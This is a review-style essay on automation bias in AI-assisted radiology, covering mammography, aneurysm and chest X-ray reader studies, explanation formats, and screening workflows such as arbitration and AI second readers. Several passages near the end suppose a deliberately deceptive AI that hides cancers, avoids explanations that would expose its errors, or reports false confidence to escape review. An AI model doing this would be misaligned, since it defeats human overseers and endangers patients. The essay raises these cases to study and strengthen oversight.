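Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of scans under different conditions. To test how readers respond to wrong advice, experimenters can make up the advice, alter the output of a real system, or choose scans on which a real system failed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. The experimenters controlled the advice in 12 of them.

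Made-up advice gives experimenters the most control, because they can attach a wrong suggestion to any scan, easy or hard. But real systems may never make such mistakes. They tend to fail on difficult scans, which readers might have misread anyway. Experimenters can account for this by having the same people read the same scans without AI, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the details.

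The scoring matters too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That includes mistakes the reader would have made alone. A better measure subtracts them:

automation bias = P(AI's wrong answer | reader saw it) − P(same wrong answer | reader did not see it)

If 40% of readers give the wrong answer after seeing it and 10% give it without help, the AI accounts for 30 percentage points.

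### Wrong suggestions at every level of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI but actually made up by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

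| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The software could also display a heatmap, so the radiologists could see more than a number.

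The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the 12 without one. Those 12 may have been harder to rate than the others, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of up to 60 points. The figures also overstate the danger to patients, because choosing category 2 instead of 1 counts as an error even though both categories mean benign.

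Experience protected radiologists most when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the experimenters' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

### False all-clears

An AI can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, after a conference abstract. The readers read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with Lunit, a commercial program that outlines suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100. Laboratory results or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

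The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. Working alone, the readers found a median of 71% of them, or about ten, so most of these cancers were visible to an experienced reader without AI. With the program, the readers found 39%, or five or six.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the missed cancers, they made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second without the program and 0.44 with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced search effort left lesions undetected. But over a 25-second reading, the difference is about 11 fixations instead of 12, which seems too small to explain so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer, noticed something odd and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. The average fixation rate for a whole mammogram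 doesn't show which explanation is right.

The program had also marked healthy tissue in 14 women without cancer, and here the readers did better with it. They correctly cleared 39% of these mammograms, compared with 21% when working alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something when they were alone. The program put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then marked anything. The low scores may have reassured them. Fixations on these falsely marked mammograms were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes this result to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract assigns it to the false alarms.)

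All ten readers examined the mammograms alone first and then with the program. In the second round, they found fewer of the cancers and cleared more of the healthy women, which would be expected if they had become more reluctant to call women back. The program may have caused this reluctance, but practice with the same mammograms could have contributed.

False all-clears are probably more dangerous than false alarms because they take longer to check. An experienced reader can reject a false alarm by looking at one place, but checking an all-clear means searching the whole image, which uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

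*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking experiment, found by contrast that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. The same shift in attention could produce both results, since it helps when the AI marks the cancer but hurts when the cancer is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

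Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. One way is to lower the score at which the program marks a region. But AuntMinnie reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, so the researchers also warn against adding marks.

### False alarms

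Less experienced readers find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues studied software for detecting aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and cause bleeding around the brain. They point out that false alarms easily outnumber true ones when a condition is rare. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If software examined 1,000 people, found the aneurysm in 19 of the 20 who have one and wrongly marked 10% of the other 980, it would raise 98 false alarms and 19 true ones.

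Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software. Ten of them contained at least one false mark. In each of two sessions, the radiologists used the software on half the scans and worked alone on the other half, so practice could not favour either condition. Kim and colleagues first showed the radiologists five correct marks to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. Both steps may have made them more willing to follow the software.

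Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. Without the software, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. With it, they were certain in only seven, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these places rose from 9 to 21. Three board-certified neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software. For three general radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14 with the software, a decline that could be due to chance.

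The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Because a missed aneurysm can be fatal, some extra MRI scans may be justified. They are harder to justify if they lead to invasive tests, but the residents recommended an invasive test only once with the software and once without it.

Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's marks for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A recommendation for another scan therefore doesn't always mean that the AI persuaded the radiologist. Many of the nine also trusted that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. That attitude would make a false all-clear more dangerous, but the experiment tested only false alarms.

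### Whether heatmaps help the reader

A reader who can see which part of the image led to the advice might be able to reject advice that came from the wrong part. Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan tested this in a survey of hospital clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results.

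| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with image-based explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps explaining the advice recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for in a heatmap.

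Heatmaps also added little when the advice was mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap accompanied it. The additional gain with the heatmap could easily be due to chance.

In one experiment, heatmaps made readers less accurate on examinations that showed an injury or disease. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant looked at images from three of 21 examinations of arms and hands, first without AI help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. On the examinations that showed an injury or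 disease, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Most of the fall came from the students, whose accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 50.7%.

Participants saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so they did not know which diagnosis it was meant to explain. A bright patch over a wrist could mean that the AI had detected a fracture there, or that the wrist had influenced its conclusion that there was no fracture. The AI also performed poorly, getting 12 of the 21 examinations right, the same number as a program that always reported nothing wrong. About 43% of the participants used mobile phones, which made subtle injuries harder to see.

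The most favourable result comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, published in *European Radiology*. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, first alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the suggestion and a heatmap. The researchers moved 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When the advice came after their decision, they wrongly changed a correct reading in 33.9% and 17.2% of cases, respectively.

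Two features of the design may have made the heatmaps seem more helpful than they are. The radiologists always saw them in the last phase, after reading every mammogram twice and seeing many wrong suggestions. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, because Pesapane and colleagues changed the suggested category but presumably kept the original model's heatmap. If that model had correctly found nothing suspicious, a suggestion altered to "suspicious" would appear beside a heatmap that didn't support it. When the model itself makes a mistake, it also produces the heatmap, which may highlight the region that caused the mistake.

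AuntMinnieEurope also reports that, after statistical adjustment, heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice to 0.56 times the original odds. This is a smaller reduction than the raw percentages imply (to about 0.38 times), so the claim that heatmaps halved the bias may overstate their effect.

### Written explanations

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which may be easier to understand than a heatmap laid over the image. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues compared the two. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's advice alone and 20 each with the advice plus a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 70% of the time. The written explanations imitated radiology reports and described features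 such as the location and severity of a finding.

Written explanations alone made participants rely too much on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful explanation. The heatmap showed participants which part of the image to compare with the text, although the same model had produced both.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be mostly accurate even when it supports a wrong diagnosis. For example, it might correctly describe a cloudy area at the bottom of the left lung but blame it on the wrong disease. Combining the two kinds of correctness gives four cases:

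| | The AI's advice is wrong | The AI's advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Helps readers notice the error | Makes readers doubt good advice |
| Explanation mostly correct | Leads readers to accept the error | Helps readers accept good advice |

Accurate explanations therefore help only when the advice is accurate too. This is a problem for protocols that verify individual statements, because every statement about the X-ray may pass the check while the conclusion is still wrong.

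In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with advice from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but multiplied their odds of accepting wrong ones by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions would then accept about 53%.

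One patient had a tumour of the lung lining, but the model suggested a different cancer, synovial sarcoma. Its rationale accurately described features such as the tumour's position and how strongly it showed up on the scan, and scored four out of five for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored five. Three of five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

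Step-by-step explanations did well in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in different formats. The last column covers cases in which both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

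| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but the last column gives little support for this, because radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed wrong advice as often as those with hardly any explanation. The explanations may instead have helped them accept correct advice. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the briefest format. The list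 of five diagnoses seems to have done the most harm, possibly because readers are less likely to consider a diagnosis that isn't listed.

Part of the gain came from better advice. The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its reasoning step by step, and in 15 when it did not. Step-by-step explanations still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant advantage for step-by-step explanations. Adjusting for decision time and the length of the texts reduced the gain over no advice from 12.2 points to 4.6. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so a radiologist could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

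### Why the results disagree

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count weights small and large experiments equally, but it shows that explanations do not reliably help. Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement in their results.

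The share of wrong advice matters most. Suppose that advice improves accuracy by g points when it is right and lowers it by h points when it is wrong. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the overall effect is

(1 − e) × g − e × h

and the advice does more good than harm only if e is less than g / (g + h). In Jabbour's experiment, standard advice without heatmaps added 2.9 points and biased advice cost 11.3. With those figures, the benefit would disappear once about 20% of the advice was as bad as the biased advice. With heatmaps, the limit would be about 33%. These limits are rough, because the standard advice may have contained mistakes and the benefit of heatmaps for biased advice could be due to chance.

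How often the AI can be wrong and still help on average also depends on the reader's skill. Participants in Rainey and colleagues' study were right only about half of the time without help. All the feedback together raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 when the AI was wrong, so it would help on average as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 74% of cases. An AI that would make a good reader less accurate can therefore still help a poor one, even though the poor reader is less able to catch its mistakes.

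An explanation that makes readers agree with the AI more often will look useful if the AI is usually right. Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of the individual case, such as a marked region on a scan, increased performance and agreement with the AI more than general descriptions of how the system works. They also found three studies in which explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. An experiment with few wrong suggestions can miss this harm because the gains on the other cases outweigh it. Experimenters have to report results for right and wrong advice separately to show whether an explanation helps people check the AI.

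Another difference is whether the reader can verify the explanation. In one of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, the written history already included scan findings of a mass near the right eye and many more in the liver. The model's explanation mostly repeated those findings and used them to support a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. A radiologist could check this reasoning against the history without having to interpret the scan. The explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study made claims about the X-ray itself, and their readers were not specialists in reading X-rays.

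The form of the explanation also limits which errors it can expose. A heatmap can show that the AI relied on the wrong part of the image, but not that it misinterpreted the right part. Text can describe the interpretation, but the radiologist still has to find the feature and decide whether the description fits. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit in cancer staging, which combines many findings to judge how far a cancer has spread. Explanations that let radiologists verify individual lesions helped them catch mistakes about those lesions, but not mistakes in how the system combined the findings.

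After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch proposed showing the AI's confidence as another possible safeguard, according to RSNA. This works only if the confidence is reliable. In one of Rainey and colleagues' examples, the AI was 99.3% confident that an abnormal examination was normal. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly confident.

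### Rare errors and deliberate ones

These experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would accept from its software, and many used very few readers or scans.

| Experiment | Readers | Scans or cases | Share with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 40, after 10 for practice | 30% |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 60 | 47% |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 20 | 50% |
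| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 | 200 | at least 30% |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 | 80 | 30% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 | 21 | 43% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 | 20 | 20% to 35% |

A high AI error rate lets an experiment collect enough mistakes to study in a few hours of reading. But readers who see several wrong suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, which would make automation bias look smaller than it is in practice. Volunteers may also take less care than they would at work, because no patient suffers if they accept bad advice. It is therefore hard to say whether such experiments understate or overstate the bias.

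Cancer was also far more common than in ordinary screening, appearing in 40 of Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied whether high prevalence could itself bias readers, using a set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer. In a real screening programme, perhaps five women in 1,000 have a cancer that readers can find. If the AI misses one of those five cancers, a radiologist sees one false all-clear in every 1,000 mammograms, after hundreds of correct ones. None of the experiments in the table measured how carefully people check after so many correct all-clears.

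Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians who had received training in AI, so warning radiologists that an AI can be wrong may not be enough. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial accompanied Taib and colleagues' paper, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, since even experienced radiologists may not notice when a software update makes it worse. These tests can detect a rise in the AI's error rate, but can't identify which scans it has wrongly cleared in daily use.

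The experiments are least informative about an AI that misleads people deliberately, because the errors were either accidental or planted without regard to which ones would be most convincing. Kayser and colleagues chose cases with roughly equal numbers of good and bad explanations, but a capable model trained to win approval would avoid the bad explanations that expose its mistakes. Song's results suggest that readers would then accept more of those mistakes. Such a model could also hide a cancer without any explanation, by leaving it unmarked.

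An opponent could respond by marking the cancer. The NHS readers and the neuroradiologists coped well with false marks, which suggests that experienced readers could judge whether the opponent's mark was correct. The residents in the aneurysm study became suspicious of many healthy arteries after software marked them, so a dishonest opponent might fool them as easily as a dishonest AI could with no opponent.

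## Who reads first and who settles disagreements

Breast screening programmes assume that any single reader will miss some cancers, so they give someone else a chance to catch them. Their workflow is an oversight protocol in everyday use, with rules for who looks at the images, what each reader knows of the others' opinions, and who decides when they disagree. Hospitals are now adding AI at different points in this workflow.

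### Two readers and an arbiter

In European programmes, two readers usually examine each mammogram. If the reading is independent, the second reader doesn't know what the first decided. When they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides. This is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screening exams. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers' extra recalls led to another 82, but also to 530 more false alarms.

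Second readers add less if they know the first reader's opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that they then copy some of the first reader's recalls. At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, a copied recall skips arbitration, so more women without cancer come back for tests.

Cases on which readers disagree are worth checking for cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that 23% of the cancers found at screening in Norway came from cases on which the two readers had disagreed. In an English audit, *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), third readers sent 27% of 5,635 arbitrated cases for further tests, and 8.4% of those women had cancer.

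### AI as the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's decisions with those of a Google system for 45,602 women screened at two London centres. They then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases again. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas, which came without scores or reasons.

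The women had been screened years earlier, so Warren and colleagues knew who later developed cancer. The table shows the share of women with cancer whom each team flagged before arbitration and the share it recalled afterward.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two people: before → after arbitration | Person and AI: before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
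| Between screenings | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

With the AI, the first stage flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that surfaced later, but arbitration removed most of this gain. The arbiters overruled the AI's recall of 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed after this screening. Based on its detection rates, the AI had flagged about 105 women who were diagnosed later, so the arbiters rejected about three quarters of its correct early warnings. They also rejected 74% of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124), so they did little to separate correct early warnings from mistakes.

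The AI's boxes explain part of this. Experts had marked the site of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. Among those 84, the AI had boxed only the cancer in 24 and the cancer plus other places in 20. In 36, it had correctly recalled the woman but boxed the wrong place, so the arbiters had good reason to reject the areas it marked. The arbiters also had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, which the AI could not use. They may have dismissed some cancers because the area looked unchanged.

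Replacing a reader with AI also gives the arbiters more work. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that the same system would cut total reading time by 32.1% and detect at least 17.7% more cancers, but the detection figure is for the stage before arbitration. The gain was smaller in a prospective study in Stockholm, where one radiologist and an AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

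### Before or after the reader decides

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that hid the AI's opinion until the normal double reading and arbitration were over. The researchers then released it only if the AI recommended recalling a woman whom the readers had cleared. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. After a further review, 55 of the 1,345 were recalled and 11 had cancer, which added about 10% to the 106 cancers found by routine screening. Arbiters had already considered and cleared four of these 11 women before seeing the AI's opinion. Follow-up is incomplete, so nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 rejected warnings were correct.

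In a German study, AI gave radiologists information before they read some mammograms and after they read others. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women whose radiologists could choose whether to use the AI. Radiologists who used it saw a "normal" tag on low-risk examinations in their worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious examinations, the AI displayed an alert only if the radiologist called the mammogram normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Alerts appeared on 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

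The "normal" tags may have made readers less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Where at least one radiologist used the AI, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations the AI tagged as normal. In the control group, where nobody could see the tags, they found cancer in 25 of 107,164 such examinations. At that rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the first group. The cancer counts are small, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the gap could be due to chance or to differences between the cases. But it is consistent with the laboratory finding that a false all-clear makes readers miss cancers.

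Reading an image before seeing the AI's advice does not reliably protect a radiologist from wrong advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions without heatmaps misled radiologists almost as often when they came after the radiologist's decision as when they came before it. A clearer benefit of reading first is a record of the radiologist's independent opinion, which lets someone else see and review any disagreement with the AI.

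### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading.

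Showing readers the score first was meant to create a "beneficial bias", with low scores discouraging false alarms and high scores making readers look harder. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

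| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, as an interim analysis had already found. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore shows that the AI-supported procedure is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening; there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would presumably have found many of the extra cancers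 at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm.

These results are compatible with automation bias, because the trial compared two complete procedures and did not measure how well radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 88 of the cancers:

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 88 cancers that the AI marks | 66 | 77 |
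| 12 cancers that the AI misses | 8 | 4 |
| All 100 | 74 | 81 |

In this invented example, the radiologists catch half as many of the cancers the AI misses as they would alone, yet their overall sensitivity rises by seven points, about as much as in the trial. A patient choosing between the two procedures should care about overall sensitivity, but an overseer who suspects an AI of deliberately misleading people should worry more about the second row, because such an AI could choose which cancers to leave unmarked.

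The Swedish radiologists used their own judgment alongside the AI's scores. They were told to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

### Why accurate predictions may not help

AI assistance does not always raise average accuracy. In Munich, five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients with each of four commercial AI systems, and none consistently made them more accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*.

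In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists and used 324 chest X-ray cases. Each radiologist read some cases with only the X-ray, some with an AI's probabilities for various findings added, some with the patient's clinical history added, and some with both. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The reference label was the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

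The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's. Their average accuracy did not improve, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

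Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions. In terms of odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4), it is

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(odds from own reading)

where L is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and works out L after allowing for what they have already seen. The radiologists fell short in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

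For example, suppose the odds of disease are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even, or a 50% chance of disease. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so its prediction should not change the odds. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence multiplies by 4 again and gets odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

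Giving the AI too little weight partly hides this mistake. With b at 0.26, the second factor of 4 shrinks to about 1.4, and the radiologist ends at 59%. But if the AI had detected a different, equally informative sign, the right answer would be 80%, and the radiologist would still say 59%. The radiologist can't tell which case applies from a probability alone. If the AI also marked the shadow, the radiologist could at least check whether it was the one they had already counted.

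Giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot by itself make a radiologist less accurate, because the answer still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move the answer in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this applied to 22.5% of the readings, and in those the AI's predictions did make radiologists less accurate.

This finding is compatible with the experiments in which radiologists followed planted errors too readily, because a radiologist can trust an AI too little on average and still accept many of its mistakes. Even an ideal reader would sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI that is usually right. Researchers who plant errors count this as automation bias, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists' trust with the level of trust the AI's accuracy justifies.

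### Cases that the AI decides alone

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a whole case to either the AI or a radiologist. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction, and it saved the radiologist's time. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction, which left few cases for joint reading. For cloudy areas in the lung, the best policy involved a radiologist, mostly working without the AI, in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis was considered harmful enough. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, joint reading would be the best choice much more often.

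This policy lets the AI's own confidence determine which cases a person sees. That is reasonable if researchers have measured how often confident predictions are wrong, and if that rate does not change. An AI that deliberately misled people could avoid review by reporting high confidence.

A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested a version of this for mammograms. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI cleared low-risk examinations on its own and radiologists read only about a third of the total. The study's abstract, on cancer.fr (2026), reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. However, the recall rate rose by 14.8%, too much to count as noninferior to standard double reading. The extra cancers must have come from the examinations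 that radiologists still read, because the AI only cleared the others.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the examinations that the AI considered normal. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in them, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. The real loss would probably be larger, because the radiologists who found those 20 cancers could often see the "normal" tag, and the control group's results suggest that readers without it would have found more.

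*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that AI systems cleared an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays on their own, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. At that sensitivity, the systems would clear about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays without a person seeing them.

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee an AI's decisions in health care. On that reading, screening programmes can for now replace at most one of the two radiologists with AI, although a looser definition of oversight might later allow AI to clear low-risk mammograms alone.

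### Arbitration compared with debate

Arbitration, like debate, focuses on disagreements, so neither can catch an error that both sides make. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian records, both readers had passed 80.7% as normal, and a consensus meeting had dismissed another 12.8%. Better arbitration could have helped only with the second group. Rereading screens to find the first group would take a lot of work, because there were only about 1.5 such cancers per 1,000 screens, and some were probably not yet visible.

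Adding a second reader who makes different mistakes is a cheaper remedy. Two AI models often make the same mistakes, but Warren and colleagues' results suggest that a person and an AI share fewer mistakes than two people do. But part of the AI's advantage came from flagging more women overall. Before arbitration, the person and the AI together flagged 11.8% of women without cancer, compared with 8.7% for two people.

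In arbitration, unlike in debate, the AI can't answer an objection. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for rejecting its warnings, given in 53.6% of cases, was that the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. An AI debater could have pointed to a slight change or explained why an unchanged area was still suspicious. None of these studies tested whether such replies would prevent more correct warnings from being rejected or just make the false ones more convincing.

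Some workflows avoid the problem by skipping arbitration. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes a rule that recalls a woman if either the radiologist or the AI flags her mammogram as abnormal. In Warren and colleagues' study, this rule would have kept all the AI's correct early warnings but also recalled about 118 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 32 after arbitration.

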